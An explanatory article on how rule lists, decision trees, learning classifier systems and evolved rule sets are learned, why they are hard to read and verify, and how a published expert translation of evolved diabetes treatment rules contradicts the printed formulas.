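# Interpreting and verifying evolved and learned rule-based systems for safety and fairness

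## What are evolved and learned rule-based systems?

A rule-based system makes decisions by checking explicit conditions. For example, it might refuse a loan if the applicant earns too little, or report a fault if an engine makes a certain sound. Experts used to write such rules by hand, and often still do. In a learned or evolved system, an algorithm chooses the conditions and the numbers in them, either from data or by trial and error. The rules still look like something a person could have written, so researchers propose them for medicine, aviation, criminal justice and other fields where a wrong or unfair decision does harm. They are easier to inspect than a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights. But no author can explain why a threshold is 40 rather than 45, and someone has to establish afterwards whether the rules are safe and fair.

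### Rules, lists, trees and ensembles

A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then take this action". The conditions test features, meaning the recorded facts about a case, such as income or age. Here is a small invented example that a lender might use, with income and debt in thousands and age in years:

- R1: if income is below 20 and debt is above 5, refuse.
- R2: if age is below 25 and income is below 40, refuse.
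- Otherwise grant.

This is a rule list, in which the rules are checked in order and the first one that applies determines the outcome. An applicant aged 40 with an income of 15 and a debt of 8 meets R1 and is refused. A 22-year-old with an income of 30 and no debt does not meet R1 but meets R2, and is also refused. A 30-year-old with the same finances meets neither rule, so the last line, called the default rule, grants the loan. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, treat the default rule as a rule whose condition is always true, which guarantees that the list gives an answer for every input.

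The rules in a rule set have no order. When several apply to one input, the system needs a method for combining their actions, usually a weighted vote. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* compares this to a democracy. In the loan example, R1 and R2 never conflict, because both lead to refusing the loan. If a third rule granted a loan to anyone without debt, the 22-year-old would satisfy one rule for refusing and one for granting, and a reader would need the weights to know the outcome.

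A decision tree is a branching series of tests on an input that ends in a leaf holding the decision. Every rule list is a decision tree and every tree has an equivalent rule list, as Angelino and colleagues point out, though conversion can change the size. If the first test is "income below 20?", the loan list becomes a tree with six leaves. If the first test is "age below 25?", the tree needs only five. Younger applicants then face one more test, "income below 40?", and older ones face at most two, "income below 20?" and then "debt above 5?". Each leaf covers a box, the set of inputs that satisfies one interval condition on each feature. For example, one box of the five-leaf tree holds everybody under 25 with an income below 40, whatever their debt.

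A tree ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Even when each tree is short enough to read, no single tree determines the ensemble's decision.

### Learning rules from data

Most tree learners are greedy. At each step, the algorithm picks the feature and threshold that best separate the cases, splits the data there, and repeats the search in each half without revisiting earlier choices. A common way to score a split is by the Gini impurity of the resulting groups. For a group in which a share p of borrowers defaulted, Gini impurity equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is 0 when all borrowers have the same outcome and 0.5 when the outcomes are evenly mixed. The method is fast, but its early choices can make the tree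 larger than necessary, as in the small example of the five-leaf and six-leaf loan trees. In theory, a greedy tree can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest tree that does the same job.

Exact learners search for the best tree of a given size. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and for a long time only tiny data sets were feasible. Newer algorithms are faster because they optimize the left and right branches independently and reuse stored solutions to subproblems. On 109 real data sets, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, found exact trees significantly more accurate than greedy ones under the same depth limit. Without the limit, the greedy trees caught up in accuracy but were much larger, so the gain from exact search is mostly compactness. Van der Linden and colleagues use the number of leaves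 as a stand-in for interpretability, an assumption they did not test with readers. Exact search also has an advantage for fairness because the learner can include a limit on group differences directly in its objective, whereas earlier attempts to build fairness into greedy splitting criteria brought no significant improvement.

Angelino and colleagues did the same for rule lists. Their algorithm, CORELS, builds lists rule by rule and discards an unfinished list as soon as its best possible completion would be worse than the best list found so far. When the search ends, the best list comes with a certificate of optimality, which guarantees that no other list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower total of training error and length penalty. On data from Broward County, Florida, the algorithm produced a list that predicts reoffending within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people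 aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score whose workings outsiders cannot see. A certified list can still be unsafe or unfair, and this one explicitly uses sex and age.

### Evolving rules

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them with a fitness function, and varies and recombines the better ones. The algorithm needs only a score from each candidate, so the designer can reward almost anything. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, count this freedom among the method's advantages, since a designer can reward rules for being short as well as accurate.

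In the Pittsburgh style, named after the university where it began, each candidate is a complete rule set or list. In one generation for the lender, the fitness function might count how many of six past borrowers a candidate would have judged correctly, by refusing those who defaulted and granting loans to the rest.

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Age | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 8 | 45 | defaulted |
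| 2 | 30 | 2 | 22 | defaulted |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 50 | repaid |
| 4 | 35 | 9 | 40 | repaid |
| 5 | 45 | 6 | 23 | repaid |
| 6 | 25 | 1 | 30 | repaid |

The population holds four lists, and each grants whatever its rules do not refuse.

| Candidate | Rules for refusing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | R1; then age below 25 and income below 60 | 5 |
| B | income below 30 and debt above 0; then R2 | 4 |
| C | debt above 5 | 3 |
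| D | everyone | 2 |

Selection keeps A and B and drops the other two. Recombination swaps their parts. One child takes the first rule of A and the second rule of B, so it matches the loan list above and classifies all six borrowers correctly. The other child gets the remaining parts and scores 3. Mutation, a small random change, lowers that child's first income threshold from 30 to 20 and raises its score to 4. The next generation therefore scores 6, 5, 4 and 4, compared with 5, 4, 3 and 2 for the previous one.

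The income threshold of 40 in the winning list's R2 is an accident of the starting population, since any threshold above 30 and up to 45 would have earned the same six points. A reader cannot see this from the finished list. With thousands of borrowers, the range of thresholds with the same score would shrink, but it would remain wide in regions with few past borrowers.

In the Michigan style each candidate is a single rule, and the whole population together is the model. This is the usual form of a learning classifier system, a method that evolves a population of rules and learns how much to trust each. The best-known one is XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995 in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*. For each input, XCS collects the rules whose conditions match, averages their reward predictions for each action, giving fitter rules more weight, and picks an action. It then compares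 the reward R that arrives with each responsible rule's prediction p. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) gives the updates, in which β is a small learning rate and ε the rule's running error:

ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(R − p)

A rule counts as fully accurate while its error ε stays below a set tolerance, and its accuracy falls steeply above that. Its fitness depends on its accuracy relative to the other rules that proposed the same action. The size of the reward does not affect fitness. Suppose a correct loan decision earns 1,000 and a wrong one earns 0. A rule that is right half the time settles near a prediction of 500 with an error of about 500, so its fitness is low. A rule that is always wrong settles at a prediction of 0 with no error, and XCS keeps it because the system is designed to predict the reward of every action in every situation. An XCS population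 therefore contains high-fitness rules that recommend bad actions, and a reader has to check the predicted reward of each rule to tell which ones these are. UCS, a later variant for labelled data, keeps only the rules with high payoff.

XCS also tends towards broad rules. If two rules are equally accurate, the broader one matches more inputs, so it gets more chances to reproduce and gradually displaces the narrower one.

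Genetic programming evolves formulas or whole programs. A candidate formula for the lender might be "income − 2 × debt", with the lender approving a loan if the result is above 10. A mutation might replace "2 × debt" with "debt × age". Zhou and colleagues note that the method has long been used to produce symbolic models, and that it requires controlling bloat, the tendency of evolved programs to grow longer without getting better.

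### Imitation and language models

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complex one that already works, usually a neural network. The lender would run the network on many applicants, real or made up, record its outputs, and fit a tree to them. The tree seldom matches the network perfectly, and Zhou and colleagues warn that approximations of this kind rarely capture a model's whole decision process and can distort it. How much that matters depends on which model makes the decisions. A proof about the tree applies to the system in use if the tree replaces the network, but not if the network still makes the decisions and the tree is only used to explain them.

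The newest method is program search with a large language model as the mutation operator. The search gives the model a program and its score, the model writes a changed version, and an automatic evaluator scores the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. Language models are also used in classifier systems. *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)*, a survey by Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), describes ROIL, which uses natural-language rules and a language model that helps determine which rules match a situation. Anyone can read such a rule, but whether it applies depends on a neural network's output.

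### Reading, explaining, testing and proving

People use "understandable" and "trustworthy" to mean several different things. Zhou and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a person's ability to follow a model's decision process unaided, as someone can by reading the loan list. Explaining one decision is a smaller task. The 22-year-old with an income of 30 can learn that R2 caused the refusal and that the same application would succeed at age 25. The applicant doesn't need to know about R1 to understand this. Such an explanation can be useful even when the model is far too large to read.

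Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and checking the answers. It can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. If an evolved list contains a bad rule that affects one applicant in 10,000, a test on 10,000 randomly drawn applicants has a (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent, chance of missing it.

Formal verification starts with a specification, an exact statement of a property that the system must satisfy, and either proves that the system satisfies it for every allowed input or finds a counterexample. For example, the specification "the list never refuses an applicant whose income is 40 or more" holds for all applicants, including those nobody tested, because R1 refuses only applicants with incomes below 20, R2 refuses only those with incomes below 40, and nothing else in the list refuses anyone. The specification "the list never refuses an applicant without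 debt" fails, and the 22-year-old is a counterexample.

For larger models, a program has to do this work. An SMT solver decides whether any values can make a formula of logic and arithmetic true. Here the formula would describe an applicant who breaks the specification. Some models are policies, which choose an action in each state of an environment and so affect which state comes next. Model checking suits policies because it explores every state a system can reach. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property it accepts as input. Even a sound and complete verifier checks only the property it is given, so the proof about incomes of 40 or more does not help an applicant whose income a clerk has typed in wrongly.

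Verification also depends on what the specification demands. A safety specification forbids an outcome, such as the car entering the junction on red or the list refusing an applicant with an income of 40 or more, and one bad case refutes it. A fairness specification compares people or groups. For example, two applicants each have an income of 30 and no debt, but the list refuses the one aged 24 and gives the loan to the one aged 25. Neither decision is wrong by itself under the lender's rules. The complaint is about the difference between them, so a verifier has to reason about two runs of the list at once. Comparing the refusal rates of younger and older applicants also requires a description of who applies, which the list does not contain. Age here is a sensitive attribute, a feature like race or sex on which a decision should not depend, or should depend only within limits that are set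 by legal and moral judgment rather than by the verifier.

### Where such systems are in use

Van der Linden and colleagues rank learned trees among the most-used machine learning models, and random forests and boosting use greedy trees as building blocks. Evolved rules are a much smaller field. Schönberner and colleagues found 63 papers on them published between March 2024 and early February 2026, of which 14 were mainly about applications.

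One of those applications classifies sleep stages from overnight recordings with 89.2 per cent accuracy and shows specialists the rules behind its answers. Another diagnoses engine faults from sound with 98.6 per cent accuracy. A descendant of XCS learned speed rules for aircraft approaching Tokyo International Airport, which reduced flight time and fuel use compared with a decision tree. Other systems help pilots choose an alternate airport in an emergency, or adjust a processor's clock frequency from within the chip. Most of this evidence comes from data sets, simulators and prototypes. For example, the Tokyo rules were learned in an air-traffic simulator, and a tutoring system was validated on simulated students. The survey also reports a test of XCS on 51 problems from five standard benchmarks for learning by reward. XCS was competitive on the simpler problems but failed completely on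 two of the benchmarks.

The survey's abstract makes a larger claim, that evolved rules are regularly used in safety-critical systems, "garnering stakeholder trust and enabling enhanced verification". None of the survey's summaries describes a formal proof about an evolved rule set. The closest they come is two safeguards that act while a system runs. In one, a formal description of the domain lets the system reject dangerous moves in two example mazes. In the other, the processor controller has a shield, a component that overrides unsafe choices. The claim is somewhat plausible, because a rule with interval conditions marks out a box, and a computer can quickly check whether two boxes overlap. But Schönberner and colleagues also list large rule populations as a continuing problem in the field, and many overlapping, weighted rules are much harder to reason about than a loan list with two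 rules.

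## Why is a rule set hard to read and debug when each rule is simple?

Checking whether one rule applies to one applicant only requires comparing numbers. Predicting what the whole system will do, or finding the cause of a wrong decision, is much harder because the effect of each rule depends on the other rules in the set. Learning algorithms also tend to leave in unnecessary conditions and rules, and running the same algorithm again may produce different rules.

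### Rules that depend on other rules

In a rule list, each rule has an unwritten condition that no earlier rule applies. In the loan list, the full condition for refusal under R2 is that the applicant is under 25, has an income below 40, and has either an income of at least 20 or a debt of at most 5. The last part is the negation of R1's condition. In a list of 30 rules, the last rule depends on 29 such negations, none of which appear in its text.

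This makes repairs unpredictable. Suppose the lender regrets refusing a 22-year-old with an income of 15 and a debt of 8. R1 produced the refusal, so a clerk deletes R1. The applicant now matches R2 and is still refused, while a 40-year-old with the same finances now gets a loan, which the clerk didn't intend.

Real lists have the same problem. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) includes an evolved list of 17 rules that predicts whether a hospital patient's blood pressure will be low, normal or high. Rule 6 predicts normal pressure if the current mean is below 97.53 mmHg. Read alone, it would cover a patient at 40 mmHg, who is in serious danger. In the list it covers only patients at 72.75 or above, because rule 3 predicts low pressure for everyone below that who reaches it. Rule 7 repeats rule 6 with an added condition and the same prediction, so it can never apply. Rules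 12 and 16 can never apply either, because rule 3 already covers their patients.

In a rule set, several rules can contribute to one decision. Schönberner and colleagues give a general formula that fits most evolved rule systems:

f(x) = Σₖ mₖ(x) · γₖ · fₖ(x)

Here x is the input, mₖ(x) is 1 if rule k matches x and 0 if not, fₖ(x) is the rule's output, and γₖ is its weight. Most systems scale the weights of the matching rules so they add up to 1.

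Suppose three rules match a loan applicant. One refuses with a weight of 0.5, and the others grant with weights of 0.3 and 0.4. If granting counts as +1 and refusing as −1, the weighted average is (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5) / 1.2, or about 0.17, so the system grants the loan. Without the rule of weight 0.4, the average is (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.8 = −0.25, and the system refuses. It also refuses if the rule of weight 0.3 is deleted instead. The decision to grant the loan depends on both granting rules, and a reader can't see this by looking at either one alone.

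How a system combines its rules matters as much as the weights. EVOTER uses the first matching rule in some tasks and the action with the largest coefficient in others. Under the largest-coefficient method, the same three rules would refuse the loan. Ten overlapping rules can match inputs in up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each combination may need its own check. For this reason, Zhang (2020) argues in *Diverse Rule Sets* that a model is not interpretable just because it is rule-based, and proposes a learner that favours rules with little overlap.

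Overlap also makes it harder for evolution to find good rules. In the Pittsburgh style, the whole rule set gets one score. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) point out in *SupRB in the context of rule-based machine learning methods* that a change in one rule can cancel the effect of an improvement in another on this score, and the search may then discard the improved rule.

### Why evolution keeps useless conditions

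EVOTER evolves complete rule sets. Each condition compares a feature with a constant or another feature, and either side can have a coefficient, an exponent or a time lag (for example, blood pressure four minutes ago), so a single condition can be quite powerful. In cart-pole, a standard simulation in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, one evolved rule was enough: push left if 0.11 × velocity³ is less than 0.87 × angle, and otherwise push right. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this curved boundary with many small steps.

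EVOTER produces a child by combining two well-scoring parents in one of three ways. It joins the top of one parent's rule list to the bottom of the other's, picks each rule at random from either parent, or adds the conditions of one parent's rule to rules with the same action in the other. Mutations then alter a threshold, a coefficient or an action, add or remove conditions and rules, or shuffle the order. The program rejects mutations that make a rule contradictory or repetitive. It also counts how often each rule has matched and does not pass on rules that have never matched to the next generation.

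Useless parts still survive in evolved rule sets. In the game Flappy Bird, the player makes a bird flap to fly through gaps between pipes. EVOTER typically finds a perfect solution within 400 generations, and Shahrzad and colleagues print one with three rules and the default "no flap". Rule 3 also leads to "no flap" and comes directly before the default, so deleting it would change nothing.

Rule 1 has nine conditions. Three of them limit the bird's vertical position to at most 0.68, 0.80 and 1.90 times the position of the next pipe's lower part, so only the limit of 0.68 has any effect. Two others compare the distance to the next pipe with the position of the pipe after it, and one is a weaker version of the other. At least three of the nine conditions are therefore redundant. Five of the six conditions in rule 2 also appear in rule 1. If the sixth holds whenever rule 1 applies, rule 1 is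 redundant too, but checking this requires knowledge of the game that the rules do not contain.

These leftovers make the rules harder to repair. If someone deletes the limit of 0.68 to make the bird flap more often, the limit of 0.80 takes over. They also have to change the same limit in rule 2.

Genetic programming researchers use the word "introns" for parts of a program that have no effect on its behaviour. Early studies found that introns make up most of an evolved program, according to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025). The best-known explanation, which *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces to Andrew Singleton, is that introns protect the working parts. A random change to a program with ten working parts and no introns always hits a working part. If the program also has 90 introns, the change hits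 a working part only 10 per cent of the time. The longer program's offspring are therefore more likely to be as good as their parent, so it spreads even though its own score is no better.

*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes a second mechanism. Recombining trees produces many very short programs. Those too short to work die out, which raises the average program length.

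Shahrzad and colleagues think protection probably explains the redundancy in their Flappy Bird rules. If so, the useless conditions helped the search, and removing them too early could harm it. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* mentions earlier experiments in which removing introns in every generation made the results significantly worse. Those experiments evolved program trees, however. EVOTER evolves lists, and it still solves its tasks even though it removes some useless parts in every generation.

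### Hundreds or thousands of rules

Michigan-style learning classifier systems have a different problem, because the whole population is the model. In *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025), UCS with ordinary interval conditions ended with an average of 536, 1,578 and 1,754 rules on three of the data sets. The paper notes that far fewer rules match any one input, so a user can concentrate on those. That helps someone who wants to understand one decision, but not an inspector who wants to know whether any applicant could get an absurd decision, since any of the rules might be responsible.

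Heider and colleagues compared several rule learners on four regression tasks. They ran each learner 64 times per task, using eight random seeds on each of eight data splits. The learners included XCSF, a descendant of XCS whose rules each contain a small linear formula, and SupRB, their own system. The table shows average model size, followed by average error on a scale where always predicting the mean would score about 1.

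| Task | SupRB: rules, error | XCSF: rules, error | Decision tree: leaves, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 3, 0.07 | 1,923, 0.06 | 556, 0.06 |
| Aircraft wing noise | 33, 0.16 | 1,618, 0.12 | 68, 0.27 |
| Concrete strength | 28, 0.14 | 482, 0.17 | 111, 0.17 |
| Building cooling | 12, 0.03 | 708, 0.02 | 27, 0.08 |

The power plant task is almost linear, and Heider and colleagues note that a single rule can solve it acceptably, yet XCSF used 1,923 rules. Large populations help such systems during training, and the scoring of individual rules does not reward a small total. In many runs, XCSF also repeatedly deleted experienced rules and created new ones to fill the gaps. Most rules in the final models were therefore fairly new, so a reader cannot assume that a rule is there because it performed well over a long time.

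The traditional remedy is compaction, which removes rules after training if the model predicts just as well without them. *Separating Rule Discovery and Global Solution Composition in a Learning Classifier System* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 2001 demonstration on breast cancer data and reports that by 2013 researchers considered the problem solved. But in the 2023 comparison, compaction removed only about 10 per cent of XCSF's rules, and the XCSF sizes in the table were measured after compaction. Most compaction methods were designed for classification, which may partly explain the poor result on numerical predictions.

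SupRB avoids the surplus by separating the discovery of rules from their selection. To discover a rule, it places a box around a training example that the current model predicts badly. It makes 20 variants with randomly widened sides, continues from the best one, and stops when further rounds bring no improvement. The score of a rule combines its accuracy a, which is 1 for a perfect fit, with the share v of the input space that its box covers:

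F = (1 + α²) · a · v / (α² · a + v)

The setting α controls how much a rule's score depends on the share of the input space it covers. At a typical value of 0.05, a rule with an accuracy of 0.9 scores 0.88 if it covers a tenth of the input space, but only 0.28 if it covers a thousandth. The score doesn't depend on other rules, so changes to them cannot cancel out an improvement. A genetic algorithm then selects a subset of the discovered rules, scoring each candidate subset by its error and number of rules. In the comparison, SupRB alternated between discovering and selecting rules 32 times. It discovered 128 rules in total and kept between 3 and 33 of them on average.

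This is a large improvement with a small loss of accuracy, though random forests of 91 to 228 trees had clearly lower errors on three of the four tasks. The rules can also be large. One rule for concrete strength has an interval for each of eight features, plus a formula with nine numbers. It came from a model of 23 rules, which would contain 575 numbers if they all had the same form. When several rules match, the model blends their formulas, so no single rule gives the prediction.

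*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) reports similar results for SupRB, with averages of 5.5 to 45.7 rules over six data sets, but warns against comparing raw rule counts between different kinds of model. The paper's system used 1,927 rules for the power plant data set, each testing only one value.

Other researchers have separated rule discovery from rule selection. Schönberner and colleagues describe HEROS, which on noisy data sometimes outperformed an older system while using a tenth as many rules. The older system did better on three of five artificial logic puzzles. Schönberner and colleagues do not consider two-phase systems fully established yet.

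### Different rules from different seeds

Evolutionary algorithms make many random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), which examines 127 data sets from software engineering, shows that the same optimizer can produce models with different structures and features when only the seed changes. This happens because many different models often fit the data almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and they call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set.

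R2 in the loan list is a small example of the problem, because its income threshold could have been anything above 30 and up to 45. In *Measuring Similarities in Model Structure of Metaheuristic Rule Set Learners*, Pätzel, Nordsieck and Hähner (2024) propose measuring the difference between two rules by counting the training examples that a boundary has to cross to turn one into the other. By this measure, R2 with a threshold of 31 is identical to R2 with a threshold of 40, since no borrower under 25 in the training data has an income between the two. They chose this deliberately, because a score based on the training data is the same for both versions and they did not want to penalize the search for picking either. But a 22-year-old with an income of 35 and no debt gets the loan under only one of them.

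The random seed can affect quality as well as structure. On the wing noise task, XCSF had an average error of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some runs must have had much larger errors than average. SupRB's standard deviation was 0.02. But when EVOTER learned to recognize activities such as walking and sitting from phone sensors, about 88 per cent of the features it used were the same across ten runs, though the rules built from those features could still have differed.

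Instability makes retraining an awkward way to fix a fault, because the new model may have a different structure and any review of the rules would have to start again. It also means that one rule set gives only a partial view of what the data support, as Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) argue in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*. They developed ways to sample from the near-best rule sets without listing them all. If nearly all of the sampled sets refuse an applicant, the data probably support the refusal. If the sets are split, the decision may depend on little more than the random seed.

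### Is a smaller model easier to understand?

The main evidence that EVOTER's models are easier to understand is that they are small. Shahrzad and colleagues compared them with decision trees and random forests on four tasks, training on 70 per cent of the data and testing on the rest, with ten repetitions. They measured size by counting conditions for EVOTER and decision points for the trees. The table gives accuracy first, then size.

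| Task | EVOTER | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.99, 5 | 1.00, 50 | 1.00, 525 |
| Breast tumours | 0.98, 5 | 0.98, 127 | 0.99, 2,014 |
| Activity, summary features | 0.96, 35 | 0.96, 262,143 | 0.97, 41,184,451 |
| Activity, raw time series | 0.93, 61 | 0.92, 2,097,151 | 0.94, 587,779,267 |

The accuracy figures are impressive for such short rule sets, but the sizes given for the larger trees are not credible. About 7,200 of the 10,299 examples in the activity data were available for training. Every leaf of an ordinary learned tree holds at least one training example, so the tree could have at most about 7,200 leaves and one fewer decision point. The reported figures of 127, 262,143 and 2,097,151 are exactly 2⁷ − 1, 2¹⁸ − 1 and 2²¹ − 1, the sizes of full trees with 7, 18 and 21 levels. The most likely explanation is that someone calculated them from the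 depth of the trees instead of counting. On the summary features, the real tree could have been at most about 200 times larger than the rule set, not 7,500 times.

Shahrzad and colleagues report an average of 142 features for EVOTER in the time-series task. That count is doubtful, because 61 conditions that each compare at most two features can use no more than 122.

Even a correct count of conditions doesn't directly measure how hard a rule is to understand. The cart-pole rule counts as one condition, as would "income below 20", but the cart-pole rule requires the reader to compare the cube of a velocity with an angle. Shahrzad and colleagues acknowledge that size is a proxy, since understanding is hard to measure.

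The search can reward short rule sets directly. In *NeuroRule* (September 2026), Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen use EVOTER to distil neural networks into rules, and add the number of conditions as a second objective. The search keeps a rule set unless another is at least as good on both accuracy and length and better on one of them. They tested this on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data, using three different splits of each data set.

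The second objective reduced the average size of the distilled rule sets from between 39 and 197 conditions to between 1.5 and 13.9. The rule sets EVOTER learned directly from the data shrank similarly, from between 48 and 181 conditions to between 3 and 11. Kodavanti and colleagues, like Shahrzad and colleagues before them, say that lists are less prone to bloat than program trees, but these figures suggest that using lists alone is not enough to prevent bloat.

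Kodavanti and colleagues also say that the shorter rule sets were generally more accurate. The averages support this for EVOTER trained directly on the data, where accuracy improved in 13 of 18 comparisons, declined in 2 and tied in 3. For the distilled rules, it improved in 8, declined in 9 and tied in 1, and no change was larger than 2.3 percentage points. That is still a good result, because removing around 90 per cent of the conditions hardly changed accuracy. With the second objective in use, distillation gave shorter rules than direct training in six of nine cases, so the claim that it does so consistently is too strong. On one division of the diabetes data, the distilled rules averaged 13.9 conditions, against 7.5 for direct training.

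A short distilled rule set may also describe the network poorly. On one division of the breast cancer data, the network classified every test case from the usual range correctly, while rule sets with an average of 1.5 conditions were right on 94.7 per cent, so they disagreed with the network on about one case in 19. Kodavanti and colleagues did not test whether people understood the rules better.

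### Rules that never fired

Shahrzad and colleagues demonstrate pruning on a medical example. For each heart-failure patient, the rules choose which of two measures to act on, ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out per beat) or serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function). A random forest trained on patient records estimated the risk of death under each choice, and no patients were treated using the rules. The random forest was a fairly weak predictor, with a correlation score of 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. By its estimates, the best evolved rule sets led to a death rate of 10.8 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent for evolved neural networks.

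One of these rule sets had 47 rules, including the default. Shahrzad and colleagues removed every rule that matched none of 300 samples, which left 29. About four of these match each patient. They call the shorter set functionally equivalent to the original.

The number of times a rule matches is a poor guide to whether it matters. In this task, the action with the largest coefficient is chosen. Every rule for ejection fraction has a coefficient of at least 0.21, while the two remaining non-default rules for creatinine have 0.04 and 0.03. Any ejection fraction rule that matches overrides them, and when none matches, the default is creatinine anyway. Deleting both would not change the decision for any patient, yet they matched 97 and 21 times and pruning did not remove them. The whole set is equivalent to "choose ejection fraction if any of its rules matches, otherwise creatinine", but a reader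 can only discover this by comparing all the coefficients.

Pruning can also remove rules that matter. Deleting a rule that matched none of the 300 samples leaves the decisions on those samples unchanged, but it could change decisions on other patients. A rule that applies to one patient in 1,000 has a 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent, chance of matching none of the samples, and a rule that applies to one in 100 has a 5 per cent chance. Two of the rules that were kept had matched only six times each, so somewhat rarer ones could easily have been among the 18 that were removed. Proving that the pruned set is equivalent to the original would require covering every possible patient.

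Dangerous inputs are often rare. If the lender's list also had a rule refusing anyone with a debt above 50, pruning by match count would delete it, because none of the six past borrowers has a debt that high. A 40-year-old with an income of 60 and a debt of 80 would then get a loan.

An unpruned rule set is not necessarily safer than a pruned one. If an evolved rule never matched a training example, it never affected a score, so its action in the rare cases it does match is close to arbitrary. Deleting it replaces one untested decision with another. The loss from deleting a rule is clearer when an expert wrote it for a known danger.

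A reward for short rule sets has the same effect. Removing a rule that matches nothing in the training data makes the set shorter without changing its accuracy on that data, so NeuroRule's search would favor the shorter set. Shahrzad and colleagues suggest steering evolution away from rules with very low match counts because they may be a sign of overfitting. That makes sense for accuracy on typical cases, but a lender who needs the rule about debts above 50 would have to exempt it from both the pruning and the length score.

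## Do people read learned rules correctly?

Only a test with readers can show whether people understand a rule set, because counting its conditions measures only its length. Researchers often skip this test. As *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points out, the literature often treats a model as interpretable just because it consists of trees or rules. In experiments, most people can apply a short rule to a given case. They find it harder to remember a set of rules, to work out what would change a decision, or to notice that the model is wrong. Experts can also misjudge rules, as seems to have happened with a set of evolved rules for treating diabetes.

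### An expert's translation of evolved rules

Shahrzad and colleagues used EVOTER to evolve rules that choose medication for hospital patients with diabetes. The data cover ten years of care at 130 US hospitals, with over 50 features such as age group, race, type of admission and diagnoses. A neural network trained on past cases predicted how patients would fare under 21 treatments, and evolution favoured rule sets with good predicted outcomes. The network predicted that under the best rule set, 99 per cent of patients would go home and avoid readmission. In the real data, 78 per cent went home and 60 per cent avoided readmission. The network was only about 80 per cent accurate, so some of this improvement may come from evolution selecting rule sets whose outcomes the network overestimated.

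A medical expert then removed redundancies from the rules and translated them into plain English. According to Shahrzad and colleagues, the expert confirmed that the rules formed a meaningful treatment policy. The paper includes both versions, and several rules don't match.

For example, rule 5 prescribes the drug tolazamide if this condition holds:

age 80 to 90 ≥ 2.29 × newborn admission

Shahrzad and colleagues describe the features as binary. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, there are four combinations to check.

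| Aged 80 to 90 | Newborn admission | Comparison | Does the formula apply? | Does the English version apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 ≥ 0 | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 ≥ 2.29 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 ≥ 2.29 | no | yes |

The last row describes an impossible patient, but the pattern is clear without it. The formula applies to everyone except newborn admissions, regardless of age. The English version does the opposite and prescribes tolazamide only for newborn admissions.

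Rules 2 and 4 have the same form and similar problems.

| Rule | Drug | Patients covered by the formula | Patients covered by the English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | glyburide | everyone except ages 10 to 20 | everyone except ages 60 to 70 |
| 4 | pioglitazone | those without a circulatory diagnosis | those with a circulatory diagnosis |
| 5 | tolazamide | everyone except newborn admissions | newborn admissions |

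Under these three formulas, a 65-year-old with a circulatory diagnosis matches the rules for glyburide and tolazamide. Under the English versions, the same patient matches only the rule for pioglitazone. When several rules match, the one with the largest coefficient determines the drug, but the printed rules have no coefficients, so a reader can't tell which one the patient would get.

Rule 1 can never apply because it requires a binary feature for tumours to be greater than 33, yet its English version covers patients who have a respiratory problem but no tumour. Rule 6, which prescribes insulin, excludes patients aged 30 to 40 and anyone with a musculoskeletal diagnosis, but its English version requires an age between 30 and 60 and a musculoskeletal diagnosis.

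Coding yes as +1 and no as −1 does not resolve the mismatch, because the formulas in rules 2, 4 and 5 still cover the same patients. Shahrzad and colleagues printed the same inequality signs in the 2022 version of the paper. However, reversing the signs in rules 4 and 5 and using −1 and +1 for the features would make both formulas match the English exactly, so the fault may lie in the printed formulas rather than in the expert's reading of them. Either way, the printed formulas and the English describe different treatment policies.

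Shahrzad and colleagues use rule 6 to show how readable rules can expose a possible racial bias. The expert translated one of its conditions, 0.18 × gender ≥ 0.38 × Asian, as "not Asian", which is correct under both codings and much easier to understand than the formula. Shahrzad and colleagues consider race medically relevant in this case, though they don't explain why. They warn that a similar condition in another field might come from incomplete data, and argue that people can find and remove it far more easily in a rule set than in other kinds of model.

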